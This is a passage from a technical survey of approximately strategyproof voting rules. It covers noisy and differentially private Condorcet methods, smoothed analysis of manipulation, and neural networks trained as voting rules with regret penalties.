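Computer checks confirmed that suitable rules exist for up to six teams. This is possible because, with the number of teams fixed, the conditions are linear inequalities in the winning probabilities. In one solution for the four-team example, a wins with probability 3/9, b with 4/9, c with 2/9 and d with 0. If a throws its match to b, b gains 5/9, less than twice the 3/9 that a loses. The solutions did not suggest a general rule, and larger cases quickly become too hard to compute. Six teams can produce 32,768 different tournaments and seven can produce more than two million,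 before allowing for symmetry.

Pennock and colleagues also found a possible route to a proof. A rule's excess is the most by which any pair's gain can exceed the loss of the team that throws the match. If a rule always elects a member of the top cycle, and its excess shrinks to zero as the number of teams grows, then a rule with no excess exists for every number of teams. This is because adding teams that lose to all the original ones turns a small tournament into a large one whose champion still comes from the original teams. The low excess in large tournaments therefore limits what pairs can gain in small ones.

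BlockBonusedWinStrength does not meet the top-cycle condition, because it gives every team some chance of winning when no team is undefeated. Ding and colleagues still listed the conjecture as open in September 2026, so the lowest λ that works for any number of teams lies somewhere between 1 and 2.

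## Condorcet voting with added noise

With an odd number of voters, one changed ballot can turn a certain win for x over y into a certain defeat, but only if x leads by a single vote.

Smoothing replaces this jump with a gradual slope. For example, x could beat y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λw/2)),

where w is the majority margin of x over y, and a larger λ makes the slope steeper. This λ has nothing to do with the selfishness of colluding teams. With 101 voters and λ = 0.1, x beats y 51% of the time if it leads by one vote, 74% if it leads by 21 and 99% if everyone prefers it. A voter who changes sides moves the probability by at most 2.5 percentage points. Voting rules trained by gradient descent need such a slope too.

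Voters have no reason to lie when there are only two alternatives, whether or not noise is added. With three, the voter in the three-cycle can gain by lying, because swapping two names on one ballot makes b certain to win. Exactly strategyproof lotteries such as the randomized Copeland rule remove this incentive, but they often fail to elect even an alternative that everyone ranks first. Rules with added noise leave a small incentive to lie, but some of them almost always elect a clear winner.

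### How privacy limits the gain from lying

The main tool for measuring this kind of noise comes from research on data protection. An election result can reveal how someone voted. *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an observer who works out from social media that all the ballots except Alice's produce a tie. The observer can then infer Alice's vote from the announced winner.

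Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn in this way. A randomized rule has privacy level t if changing one ballot never multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes by more than e^t. At level 0, the ballots have no effect, and higher levels mean less privacy. Most authors write ε for this level, but here ε already stands for the gain from lying.

A private rule also gives voters little reason to lie. Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, use this connection, which goes back to work by McSherry and Talwar in 2007. Suppose a voter's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and her expected utility is U if she is honest and U′ if she lies. The lie multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most e^t, so it multiplies her expected utility by at most e^t as well. Her gain is therefore

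U′ − U ≤ (e^t − 1)U ≤ e^t − 1.

A rule with privacy level t is thus ε-strategyproof for ε = e^t − 1. The definition also prevents a lie from making any outcome much less likely, and using both bounds lowers ε to (e^t − 1)/(e^t + 1).

| Privacy level t | Limit e^t − 1 | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 1.718 | 0.462 |

The simple limit reaches 1, the whole utility scale, at about t = 0.69 and is useless from there on. Companies have accepted much higher values of t for other purposes. *Differentially Private Condorcet Voting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites 14 for Apple's iOS 10 and 43 for iOS 11. At those values, even the lower limit is almost 1.

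Birrell and Pass give several reasons why voters may not lie for a small possible gain. Lying may trouble a voter's conscience, finding a useful lie takes effort, and a cautious voter who is unsure about the other ballots may not bother. These reasons are less convincing for an organised group. If k voters change their ballots together, the factor e^t becomes e^(kt), so the protection weakens as the group grows.

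A private voting rule cannot be Condorcet-consistent. If an alternative has no chance of winning in one profile, a private rule cannot give it a chance in a profile that differs by one ballot. Since any profile can be turned into any other by changing one ballot at a time, an alternative that can win in one profile must have some chance in every profile, even when another alternative is the Condorcet winner. For the same reason, no private rule can completely exclude Pareto-dominated alternatives.

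### Three noisy Condorcet rules

Li and colleagues build private rules by adding noise to each pairwise contest. If the noisy results contain a Condorcet winner, that alternative wins the election. Otherwise, the rule discards the results and draws new noise. They study three kinds of noise, which give x the following chance of beating y when its true margin is w:

- **Laplace noise** adds a random number to the margin. The density of this number at z is (λ/2)e^(−λ|z|), so small changes are the most likely. If x leads or ties, it wins the contest with probability 1 − e^(−λw)/2. If it trails, the probability is e^(λw)/2.
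- **Exponential noise** uses the slope from the start of this section, 1/(1 + e^(−λw/2)).
- **Randomized response** keeps the true result with probability e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and reverses it otherwise, whatever the margin. A fair coin decides ties.

The number of draws needed can grow exponentially with the number of alternatives, but a computer does not have to carry them out. An alternative's chance of election is proportional to the product of its chances of winning each of its m−1 contests, so the computer can calculate every alternative's chance directly and draw the winner once. Under randomized response without ties, the chance of electing an alternative with k Copeland points is proportional to e^(λk).

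The table shows which properties survive.

| Property | Laplace | Exponential | Randomized response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an alternative up a ballot never lowers its chance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A Pareto-dominated alternative is never likelier to win than one that dominates it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A Condorcet winner is always at least as likely to win as any rival | Only if λ is large enough | Only if λ is large enough | Yes |
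| Taking part always raises the chance of a voter's favourite | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strategyproof | Approximately | Approximately | Approximately |

A Condorcet winner's chance is at least the following multiple of any rival's:

- 2e^λ(1 − e^(−λ)/2)^(m−1) under Laplace noise;
- (1 + e^(λ/2))/(1 + e^(−λ/2))^(m−1) under exponential noise;
- e^λ under randomized response.

For Laplace and exponential noise, this multiple can fall below 1 because these rules depend on margins. Suppose 51 voters rank a over b over c, and 50 rank b over c over a. Then a is the Condorcet winner but beats each rival by only one vote, while everyone prefers b to c. With λ = 0.5, the chances are as follows.

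| Noise | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 61.5% | 38.5% | Almost 0 |
| Exponential | 41.9% | 58.1% | Almost 0 |
| Randomized response | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Exponential noise favours b, which loses one contest by a single vote and wins the other by 101. Randomized response favours the Condorcet winner but gives c an almost one-in-five chance of winning, even though every voter prefers b to c.

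The rules are not exactly strategyproof because they fail one of Gibbard's two conditions. They are nonperverse, since moving an alternative up a ballot never lowers its chance of winning. But they are not localized, because swapping two adjacent alternatives can change the chance of a third. When voter 1 in the three-cycle swaps a and b on her ballot, she also lowers the chance of c, her last choice.

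Li and colleagues state that the privacy level of each rule is at most 2(m−1)λ. One changed ballot multiplies an alternative's chance of winning each of its m−1 contests by at most e^λ, and the redrawing can have an equally large total effect. This reasoning is sound for exponential noise and randomized response. But with Laplace noise, a changed ballot can move a margin by two and so multiply the chance by e^(2λ), which makes the safe limit 4(m−1)λ. With four or more alternatives and a large electorate, the two profiles that Li and colleagues use to prove a lower limit give this rule a privacy level above their upper limit.

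These limits require a lot of noise. Suppose there are ten alternatives and the organisers want to guarantee that no lie gains more than 0.1. Setting e^t − 1 = 0.1 gives t ≈ 0.095, and so λ ≈ 0.0053 for exponential noise and randomized response, and half that for Laplace noise. Randomized response then elects a Condorcet winner, even one that every voter ranks first, at most 10.2% of the time, compared with 10% for a uniformly random choice.

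The other two rules do much better in a large electorate. If a Condorcet winner leads every rival by at least 2,000 votes, it wins at least 95% of the time under exponential noise and at least 97% under Laplace noise. That lead is tiny in a national election, but a committee of 20 is too small for any lead to stay mostly intact after the noise is added.

### Measuring how close another result was

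Birrell and Pass show how to add noise to any deterministic rule, including rules that do not use pairwise contests. For each alternative, they count how many ballots would have to change for the original rule to elect it. This distance, d, is zero for the true winner. They then choose the winner by a lottery in which an alternative's chance falls slowly as d rises. Changing one ballot changes each distance by at most one, so no single voter has much influence.

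In their main construction, an alternative's chance is proportional to 1 − ξd, or zero if this is negative, where

ξ = ε / (m(m + 1 + ε)).

The resulting rule is ε-strategyproof and never elects an alternative whose distance is 1/ξ or more. For an election with three alternatives and 100 million voters, Birrell and Pass set ε to 0.001 and calculate that the rule can elect only alternatives within 12,500 ballots of winning. When the method is applied to Copeland's rule, a Condorcet winner who leads each rival by more than 25,000 votes is certain to win, because changing 12,500 ballots cannot remove that lead. A rule that guarantees a winner in this way cannot be differentially private, but it can still be approximately strategyproof.

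Their other construction makes each alternative's chance of winning proportional to (1 + ε)^(−d/2). Its privacy level is ln(1 + ε), so it is ε-strategyproof by the argument above. In the same election with ε = 0.005, the chance of electing an alternative more than 5,000 ballots from winning is below 0.00001. The accuracy guarantee is very weak when one ballot could change the result. With three alternatives, the rule may then miss the original winner with a probability of about 0.67, roughly the same as choosing at random.

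Birrell and Pass argue that this kind of noise is useful only if ε is well above 1/n, because otherwise the ballots hardly affect the result. Under a t-differentially private rule, for example, changing all n ballots changes any alternative's chance of winning by a factor of at most e^(nt), which is about 1.1 when t = 1/(10n).

They also state a stronger result, that if ε is below 1/(nm³), the only ε-strategyproof rules are Gibbard's mixtures of unilateral and duple rules. This cannot be right if those mixtures are exactly strategyproof, because a rule that uses Copeland's rule with probability ε and otherwise picks a winner at random without using the ballots is ε-strategyproof, yet voters can still gain slightly by lying. The proof considers only evenly spaced utilities, but Gibbard's theorem requires considering all utilities. The counterexample is hardly a useful voting rule, though,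 since it almost always ignores the ballots.

Lee (2015), in *Efficient, Private, and eps-Strategyproof Elicitation of Tournament Voting Rules*, combines noise with asking voters fewer questions. The resulting algorithms find approximate winners efficiently, protect voters' privacy and are ε-strategyproof. They apply to every rule that depends only on how many voters prefer each candidate to each other candidate, including the Copeland, Borda, maximin and Kemeny rules. When there are many candidates, Lee's results improve on earlier approximation guarantees for ε-strategyproof voting.

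Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, shows why a sample can replace a full count for such rules. With ten alternatives there are 45 pairs. If the organisers put each pair to 1,821 randomly chosen voters, there is at least a 99% chance that all 45 estimated shares are within five percentage points of the truth. This takes about 82,000 questions, however large the electorate is. The sample may give the wrong winner if the true share in any pair is within five points of 50%.

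Sampling also reduces the incentive to plan a lie. In an electorate of 100 million, each voter has less than a 0.1% chance of being asked, so her expected gain from deciding in advance to lie is at most 0.001. Once she is asked, however, her answer could settle a close contest, and only noise in the result limits what she can gain by lying.

### The price for narrow winners

The three-cycle shows what any approximately strategyproof rule must give up, whatever kind of noise it uses. The three voters rank the alternatives abc, bca and cab. Let p, q and r be the chances that a, b and c win.

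Suppose each voter values her top two alternatives almost equally and her last at 0. Voter 1 then cares only about avoiding c, and her expected utility is almost 1 − r. If she swaps a and b on her ballot, b becomes the Condorcet winner, leading each rival by one vote. Let B be the chance that b wins in this new profile. Her utility after the lie is then at least about B, so an ε-strategyproof rule must satisfy

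B ≤ 1 − r + ε.

Voter 2 can make c the Condorcet winner in the same way, and voter 3 can do this for a. If C and A are the chances of these two Condorcet winners, then C ≤ 1 − p + ε and A ≤ 1 − q + ε. Since p + q + r = 1, adding the three conditions gives

A + B + C ≤ 2 + 3ε.

At least one of the three Condorcet winners therefore wins with probability at most 2/3 + ε when it has a one-vote lead.

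As in the earlier three-cycle examples, adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings extends this to every larger odd electorate, and ranking new alternatives last extends it to more alternatives. The rule may respond to the extra ballots, but the argument holds for any p, q and r with the same sum.

With three alternatives and an odd number of voters, a mixture of two rules attains this limit. It uses the Condorcet rule with probability 3ε and the randomized Copeland rule otherwise. Lying gains at most 1/3 under the Condorcet rule and nothing under the randomized Copeland rule, so it gains at most ε under the mixture. A Condorcet winner wins with probability 3ε + (1 − 3ε) × 2/3, which equals 2/3 + ε.

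The next table compares several rules on the profiles above, with λ = 1 for the noisy rules. The gain is voter 1's benefit from making b the Condorcet winner if she values a and b almost equally.

| Rule | Chance of b after the lie | Voter 1's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet rule | 100% | 0.333 |
| Laplace noise | 78% | 0.157 |
| Randomized response | 67% | 0.089 |
| Exponential noise | 51% | 0.026 |
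| Randomized Copeland | 67% | 0 |

When the winner, b, leads by one vote, the noisy rules do worse than randomized Copeland and the mixture. Randomized Copeland elects b slightly more often than randomized response does and gives voters no reason to lie. The mixture could elect b 82% of the time while allowing the same gain from lying as Laplace noise.

The limit need not apply to a winner with a large lead, because no single ballot can remove that lead. If x leads every rival by 2,000 votes, at least 1,000 ballots must change before x stops being the Condorcet winner. A rule can lower x's chance of winning slightly with each change, so that no voter gains much, and still elect x almost always when the lead is intact. Laplace noise, exponential noise and the constructions of Birrell and Pass all do this. Randomized response and the mixture cannot, because they do not take the size of the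 margins into account.

Birrell and Pass prove a related limit for any deterministic rule under which each of m ≥ 3 alternatives can win. If an ε-strategyproof lottery agrees with such a rule in every profile with probability at least (1 + ε)(m − 1)/m, the rule is a dictatorship. For three alternatives and ε = 0.05, this threshold is 70%. The three-cycle gives a similar limit, about 72%, but also shows that the disagreement can occur in a profile with a Condorcet winner.

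Privacy lowers narrow winners' chances even more. Li and colleagues prove that a rule with privacy level t cannot guarantee that a Condorcet winner is more than e^t times as likely to win as each rival. Suppose a rule guarantees a factor of α, and changing one ballot replaces the Condorcet winner a with b. Then a is at least α times as likely to win as b before the change, and b is at least α times as likely as a after it, so the ratio of their chances changes by a factor of at least α². One ballot can change each candidate's chance by a factor of at most e^t, so it can change the ratio by at most e^(2t). Therefore α² ≤ e^(2t), and α is at most e^t.

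In *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy*, they show that a very simple rule attains this limit. It gives a Condorcet winner the chance

e^t / (e^t + m − 1)

and shares the rest equally among its rivals. If there is no Condorcet winner, all alternatives have the same chance. With ten alternatives and t = 0.1, a Condorcet winner's chance is only 10.9%, compared with 20% under the randomized Copeland rule. As with randomized response, a larger lead does not help.

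Privacy weakens the guarantees much less when voters agree. If every voter prefers x to y, a private rule that treats all alternatives equally can make x up to e^(nt/(m−1)) times as likely to win as y, and Li and colleagues give a rule based on Borda scores that guarantees the square root of this factor. Both factors grow rapidly with the number of voters, because many ballots must change to reverse a unanimous preference. The guarantee for Condorcet winners cannot grow like this because a Condorcet winner may lead by only one vote in an electorate of any size.

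Protecting narrow winners can also conflict with excluding narrow losers. When the other ballots are tied, reversing one ballot can turn the Condorcet winner into the Condorcet loser, the alternative that loses every contest. If a private rule makes every Condorcet winner at least α times as likely to win as any rival, and makes every rival of a Condorcet loser at least η times as likely to win as that loser, then αη can be at most e^t. If either factor equals e^t, the other can be at most 1, so the rule cannot guarantee any advantage in that comparison.

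### Perturbing the electorate instead

Smoothed analysis has a similar name but leaves the voting rule unchanged. Spielman and Teng introduced it in 2004 to study algorithms that are slow in the worst case but may be fast in practice. It measures how an algorithm performs when the worst possible input is changed slightly at random. According to *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024), Baumeister and colleagues brought the idea to social choice in 2020, as did Xia independently.

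For voting, the random changes are made to the ballots, to find out how often an ordinary rule such as Copeland's can be manipulated when the electorate is unfavourable but not completely fixed. In *The Impact of a Coalition*, Xia (2022) imagines an adversary who chooses each voter's probability distribution over rankings from a permitted set. Each distribution must give every ranking at least some minimum probability. The voters then draw their ballots independently.

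Suppose the adversary can combine the permitted distributions so that, averaged over the electorate, all rankings are equally likely. Xia proves that the highest probability with which some group of at most B voters can manipulate the result is then of the order of

min(B/√n, 1).

This holds for Copeland's rule, maximin, single transferable vote and rules based on points, such as plurality and Borda, if ties are broken in a fixed order and the number of alternatives does not change. It holds because random differences between vote totals are typically about √n, so the chance that a total falls within B votes of a tie is about B/√n. For one voter in an electorate of a million, that chance is on the order of one in a thousand. The true figure may be much higher or lower, since the formula leaves out a constant that can depend heavily on the number of alternatives.

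Xia's theorem includes the case where every voter is equally likely to have any ranking. For this case, Mossel and Rácz's general lower bound for a single manipulator falls as n⁻⁶⁷, while earlier upper bounds for common rules fell only as n^(−1/2). Xia's theorem shows that the upper bounds had the right order for the rules it covers. If the permitted distributions keep the expected result far from any tie that manipulators could exploit, a small group's chance of successful manipulation falls exponentially with the number of voters.

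Electing the alternative with the fewest points is harder. Under point-based rules other than veto, a sufficiently large group of B voters can do this with probability of the order of (B/√n)^(m−1), as long as B is below √n. With three alternatives, a group with about a one in a hundred chance of manipulating successfully in some way would have about a one in ten thousand chance of electing the last-placed alternative, ignoring constants.

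These probabilities measure how often a voter can profit by lying, whereas ε measures the most a voter can gain by doing so. In the three-cycle, voter 1 can gain almost the whole utility scale under Copeland's rule, however rare such profiles are. Adding noise limits that gain, but a Condorcet winner with a narrow lead may then lose. Such narrow leads and opportunities to manipulate are both rare in a large, evenly divided electorate, for the same reason.

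Xia's estimates depend on voters drawing their ballots independently. One can relax this assumption by adding another adversary, who sees the ballots and changes a fixed share of them, such as 1%. If all rankings are equally likely on average, the highest probability of manipulation no longer falls as the electorate grows, because the adversary can move a near-balanced election to a point where a few votes decide it. An ε-strategyproof rule still keeps its guarantee, because that guarantee holds for every possible set of ballots.

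## Voting rules learned by neural networks

In the noisy Condorcet rules of the previous section, a designer chooses how steeply an alternative's chance of winning rises with its support. A computer can instead learn this steepness from examples, along with thousands or millions of other numbers that define a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews the research on such rules.

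A differentiable rule takes the ballots or the pairwise counts as a list of numbers and returns each alternative's probability of winning. These probabilities change smoothly with the rule's parameters, written θ. To train the rule by gradient descent, a computer generates a batch of elections, applies the rule, and uses a loss function to measure how bad the results are. It then calculates which small change in θ would reduce the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats the process with new elections.

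Copeland's rule cannot be trained this way because its winner changes in jumps. A simple differentiable version has one parameter, κ, and gives an alternative with k Copeland points a chance of winning proportional to e^(κk). If κ is 0, all alternatives have the same chance. As κ grows, the rule approaches Copeland's rule with ties broken by a fair lottery. Randomized response uses the same formula, but here κ is set by training. A neural network usually ends with the same kind of formula, but replaces the Copeland points with scores that it calculates from the ballots in several layers.

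### Turning strategyproofness into a penalty

Suppose voter i's honest ballot is Pᵢ and the other voters submit P₋ᵢ. Her regret is

Rᵢ(θ) = max over P′ᵢ of [uᵢ(P′ᵢ, P₋ᵢ; θ) − uᵢ(Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ; θ)],

where uᵢ is her expected utility and P′ᵢ is any ballot she could submit. Regret is never negative, because she can always submit her honest ballot. Instead of keeping regret below a fixed ε in every profile, training tries to minimise

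L(θ) + μ × average regret,

where L measures how badly the rule does at its main task, such as electing Condorcet winners, and μ sets the weight of the penalty.

At the start of each training step, the computer holds the voting rule fixed and searches for the ballot, truthful or not, that would benefit each voter most. If there are few alternatives, it can try every ranking. If ballots consist of numerical scores, it can start from one ballot and repeatedly adjust the scores in the direction that raises the voter's expected utility.

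The outer update then keeps these lies fixed and changes θ to reduce the loss, which includes the gain from lying. Different lies may work better under the new rule, so the next step starts with a new search. Some versions also raise μ while regret remains too high.

The differentiable version of Copeland's rule shows what the penalty does. Suppose voter 1 in the three-cycle values a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0. Her best lie is to swap a and b in her ranking, which makes b the Condorcet winner.

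| κ | Chance that b wins after the lie | Voter 1's regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44% | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.055 |
| 2 | 87% | 0.163 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.224 |

Suppose the loss is the chance that b fails to win when it is the Condorcet winner, plus μ times voter 1's regret in the three-cycle. At κ = 2, raising κ by 0.1 would raise b's chance by about 0.013 and the regret by about 0.009. The update therefore makes the rule steeper when μ = 1 and flatter when μ = 2. Training leads to a compromise between electing Condorcet winners and discouraging lies that depends on μ.

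### Why auctions are easier

Dütting and colleagues introduced regret training for auctions in 2017. One advantage auctions have over voting is that a payment can cancel the gain from a lie. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If a bidder values the item at 10 and her rival bids 7, she pays 7 whether she bids 8 or 10. If she values it at only 5, she could win by bidding 8, but she would pay 7 and lose 2.

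Bids also vary continuously, so the inner search can improve a false bid in small steps. A search over rankings must instead compare whole ballots or use an artificial blend of them, because there is no ranking between abc and bac.

Some auction networks, such as RochetNet, need no training penalty to discourage misreporting. RochetNet learns a menu of outcomes and prices and gives the buyer the entry that is best according to her reported values, so she has no reason to misreport them. The equivalent for voting would be a mixture of unilateral and duple rules in which training chooses only the weights. Such a rule would be exactly strategyproof, but no amount of training could guarantee a Condorcet winner among m candidates more than a 2/m chance of being elected.

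### Whether smoothness escapes the impossibility

Differentiability does not by itself exempt a voting rule from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. For a given number of voters, there are only finitely many profiles of rankings, so the network can receive only finitely many inputs. A smooth function can take any values at finitely many points, so smoothness does not restrict how the rule treats actual ballots. A network that returns probabilities is a randomized rule, so Gibbard's theorem on lotteries applies. If the organisers always elect the alternative with the highest probability, the rule selects a single winner and the original theorem applies.

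Smoothness matters more when preferences and outcomes both vary continuously, as when people divide goods. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover this case, because many rankings are impossible if everyone wants more of each good. In *Strategy-proof Allocation Mechanisms at Differentiable Points*, Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein (1981) studied the structure of strategyproof mechanisms at points where the outcome responds smoothly to people's preferences.

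A mechanism is nonbossy if nobody can change what others receive without changing what she receives herself. According to one theorem, a mechanism that is both strategyproof and nonbossy is, at differentiable points, a serial dictatorship, in which people choose in a fixed order.

Olson (1991), in *Dominant and Nash Strategy Mechanisms for the Assignment Problem*, studied the related problem of assigning items such as offices without using money. He showed that a strategyproof and nonbossy rule can use only people's rankings of the items, not how strongly they prefer one to another, so asking for more detailed ballots does not help in that setting.

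Without nonbossiness, other mechanisms are possible. *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with many goods* (Momi, 2017) describes one that Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein constructed for three people. The first person's preferences determine whether the second or the third receives everything. The first always receives nothing, so she cannot gain by lying, and the other two cannot affect the outcome. The mechanism is therefore strategyproof, and it is also Pareto-efficient, though no one person always gets everything.

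This freedom may be limited. Momi proves that if there are at least as many goods as people, every strategyproof and Pareto-efficient mechanism gives everything to one person, although which person may depend on the reported preferences.

Even this exception does not apply to elections. All voters share the same outcome, so a voter who changes it for others also changes it for herself, which makes every voting rule nonbossy. Public goods are also shared by everyone. In *A Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Public Good Economies*, Moreno and Moscoso (2001) prove that strategyproof mechanisms for choosing public goods are dictatorial even if everyone's utility function is continuous, increasing and concave.

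Choices along a single line are an exception, because the median rule is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. But even this rule has a local dictator. Suppose three voters favour tax rates of 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is 20%, and if the middle voter's favourite shifts slightly, the outcome shifts by the same amount. Small shifts by the other two have no effect. The mean responds smoothly to every voter, but the middle voter can gain by exaggerating. If she reports 0%, the mean falls from 30% to about 23%, closer to the 20% she wants.

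### Rules trained on honest ballots

Most experiments with learned voting rules assume that voters are honest. In *Learning to Elect*, Anil and Bao (2021) trained networks to pick the candidate with the highest total utility from the voters' rankings alone. They generated elections with 2 to 99 voters and 2 to 29 candidates, drew each voter's utilities at random, and converted these into rankings.

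The main networks had about ten million parameters and were trained on about 20 million elections. They treated the ballots as an unordered set, so the order of the voters could not affect the result. The table shows how often each rule chose the best candidate when all combinations of utilities were equally likely. The egalitarian measure adjusts total utility for inequality between voters.

| Rule | Highest total utility | Best on the egalitarian measure |
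|---|---|---|
| Learned networks | 67–69% | 65–66% |
| Borda | 56% | 58% |
| Copeland | 52% | 53% |
| Maximin | 50% | 50% |
| Plurality | 42% | 40% |

The theoretical rule for maximising average total utility gives each place on the ballot points equal to the average utility of the candidates ranked there. This rule found the best candidate 65% of the time. The networks did so slightly more often because their training rewarded finding the best candidate rather than maximising average total utility.

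With three candidates, the theoretical rule amounts to giving three points for first place, one for second and none for last. In the three-cycle, every candidate has four points. If voter 1 swaps a and b, b has six points and wins. The best rule for honest voters can therefore be manipulated by the same lie as Copeland's rule, and so can a network that imitates it closely. Anil and Bao did not test for manipulation, and they warned against relying on such networks before someone has analysed their worst-case behaviour.

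DeepVoting, which Matone and colleagues introduced in 2024, targets strategic abstention. According to An and Du, the network first learns to copy a standard rule. Further training then reduces a probabilistic version of the no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a better result by not voting. The paradox is easier to check for than full regret, because each voter has only one alternative to an honest ballot. But a rule that never rewards abstention, such as plurality voting, may still reward lying.

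Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, tested whether neural networks that pick the same winners as a voting rule also acquire the rule's other properties. They trained three types of network to imitate plurality voting, Borda's rule and Copeland's rule in elections with up to 77 voters and seven alternatives. All three rules are neutral, meaning they treat all alternatives alike.

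One network copied plurality with 95.4% accuracy. To test neutrality, Hornischer and Terzopoulou renamed the alternatives in 50 ways for each of 400 profiles. In 19.5% of the profiles, the network's result failed to follow at least one renaming. This test is stricter than the accuracy test, which considers each profile only once. If the network's errors had been independent, it would have failed in about 90% of profiles, so the errors were probably concentrated in a minority of difficult elections.

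Averaging a network's scores over every possible renaming of the candidates makes any network neutral, whereas adding renamed copies of elections to the training data did not reliably help. Hornischer and Terzopoulou also trained networks directly on properties such as Condorcet-consistency, without a rule to copy. With averaging, the best of these networks elected the Condorcet winner alone in 96.8% of the sampled profiles that had one, compared with 95.5% for Borda's rule and 100% for Copeland's.

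They did not test strategyproofness, but their results suggest that training a network to copy a rule's winners is a poor way to make it strategyproof. Whether a voter can gain by lying often depends on a few close elections, which have little effect on average accuracy.

### Training against strategic voters

Li, Shah and Giusti (2026), in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, include strategic voters in the training. Voters give each candidate a score, and one network, trained to maximise social welfare, turns these scores into winning probabilities. A second network turns voters' true utilities into strategic ballots and is trained to maximise each strategic voter's expected utility. This second network replaces the inner search, learning one general strategy instead of searching again in every election.

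Li and colleagues explain why a rule that works well for honest voters may need protection against strategic voting. Suppose a rule elects the candidate whose lowest score from any voter is highest. One voter values x at 1 and y at 0.8, and another values x at 0.3 and y at 0.9. If both are honest, y wins, because its lowest score is 0.8. If the first voter instead gives y a score of 0, x wins. She gains 0.2, but the lowest utility among the voters falls from 0.8 to 0.3.

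In the experiments, about 20% of voters used the strategic network and the rest were honest. Li and colleagues first trained the two networks together. They then fixed the voting rule and trained a new strategic network against it, to see whether the protection would hold against voters the rule had not met before. The outcome depended on what these voters knew:

- If they knew only their own utilities, the rule consistently achieved higher welfare than one trained on honest ballots.
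- If they knew everyone's utilities, the rule was resilient in six of the nine combinations of data and welfare measure.
- If they knew who would win if everyone were honest, the protection was unreliable.

Even in the last case, welfare stayed high if the voting rule continued to train as the voters adapted. In practice, this would mean changing the rule after each election. Voters might then misreport their preferences to influence the next rule, a danger that An and Du discuss for repeated auctions.

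Li and colleagues report social welfare and the strategic network's training loss, but not the share of false ballots that helped the voters who cast them or the largest gain from one. Welfare can be high even when regret is high, since one voter may gain a lot by lying without much affecting the total.

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) tested existing voting rules instead of learned ones. They trained networks of various sizes to cast a single voter's ballot in elections with up to 21 voters and six alternatives. According to Hornischer and Terzopoulou, sufficiently large networks learned to manipulate every rule in the study profitably, even when their only information was which alternative beat which.

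The study included Split Cycle, a Condorcet-consistent rule that cancels the narrowest victory in every majority cycle and then elects the alternatives with no remaining defeats. Split Cycle seemed more resistant to manipulation than plurality voting or Borda's rule, but it was not immune.

The three-cycle shows how a voter can gain with so little information. Suppose one of many voters ranks a over b over c and knows only that this cycle exists. Under Copeland's rule with a tie-break that favours c, she can swap a and b on her ballot. If a leads b by one vote, the swap makes b the Condorcet winner, which she prefers to c. If the lead is larger, c still wins. She doesn't need to know the margin because the swap never gives her a worse result.

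### When low measured regret is misleading

Measured regret is only as reliable as the inner search for profitable lies. An and Du cite You and colleagues (2026), who found that this search can miss such lies in auction networks. A network may therefore look almost strategyproof during training even though bidders can still gain from lies that a stronger search would find.

The same thing can happen in voting. Suppose that in the three-cycle, the search blends voter 1's ballots, so that she gives a share s of her vote to b over a and the rest to a over b. The margin of a over b is then 1 − 2s. Suppose also that b beats a with probability

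1 / (1 + e^(20(1 − 2s))).

The slope of this function is less than 0.0000001 at s = 0, her honest ballot, so a search that starts there and moves in small steps will hardly move. Yet at s = 1, b is almost certain to beat a. Training could lower the measured regret by flattening the rule around honest ballots without removing the profitable lie.

Starting from several different ballots makes the search more reliable, and with few alternatives the computer can try every ranking. But even if the search is perfect in each sampled election, the result is only an average across elections. Under Copeland's rule with three voters, three alternatives and a fixed tie-break, if all rankings are equally likely and every voter values her second choice at 0.9, average regret is 1/54, or about 0.019, but a voter in a three-cycle can gain 0.9. Close contests are rarer in larger random electorates, so average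 regret can be even lower there without any training.

The result also depends on which utilities the test includes. In the earlier example with κ = 0.3, voter 1 had no regret when she valued b at 0.9. If she values it at 0.99, the same lie gains her about 0.009.

Claims about learned rules can be checked against the previous section's limit of 2/3 + ε for narrow Condorcet winners. If a network appears to elect every Condorcet winner with near certainty and to have almost no regret, the tests must have left out some profiles or some lies.

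For a small committee, a computer can find the exact value of ε by checking every lie in every profile. Expected utility is a weighted sum, so the largest gain from any lie occurs when the voter values her top few alternatives at 1 and the rest at 0. With m alternatives, only m − 1 such patterns need to be checked. If seven voters choose among four alternatives, and the rule ignores who cast which ballot, there are 2,035,800 profiles, and checking them all takes fewer than a billion comparisons. With 55 voters and five alternatives, the maximum in Hornischer and Terzopoulou's later experiments, there are about 10⁴⁶ profiles, so a computer can check only a tiny sample.
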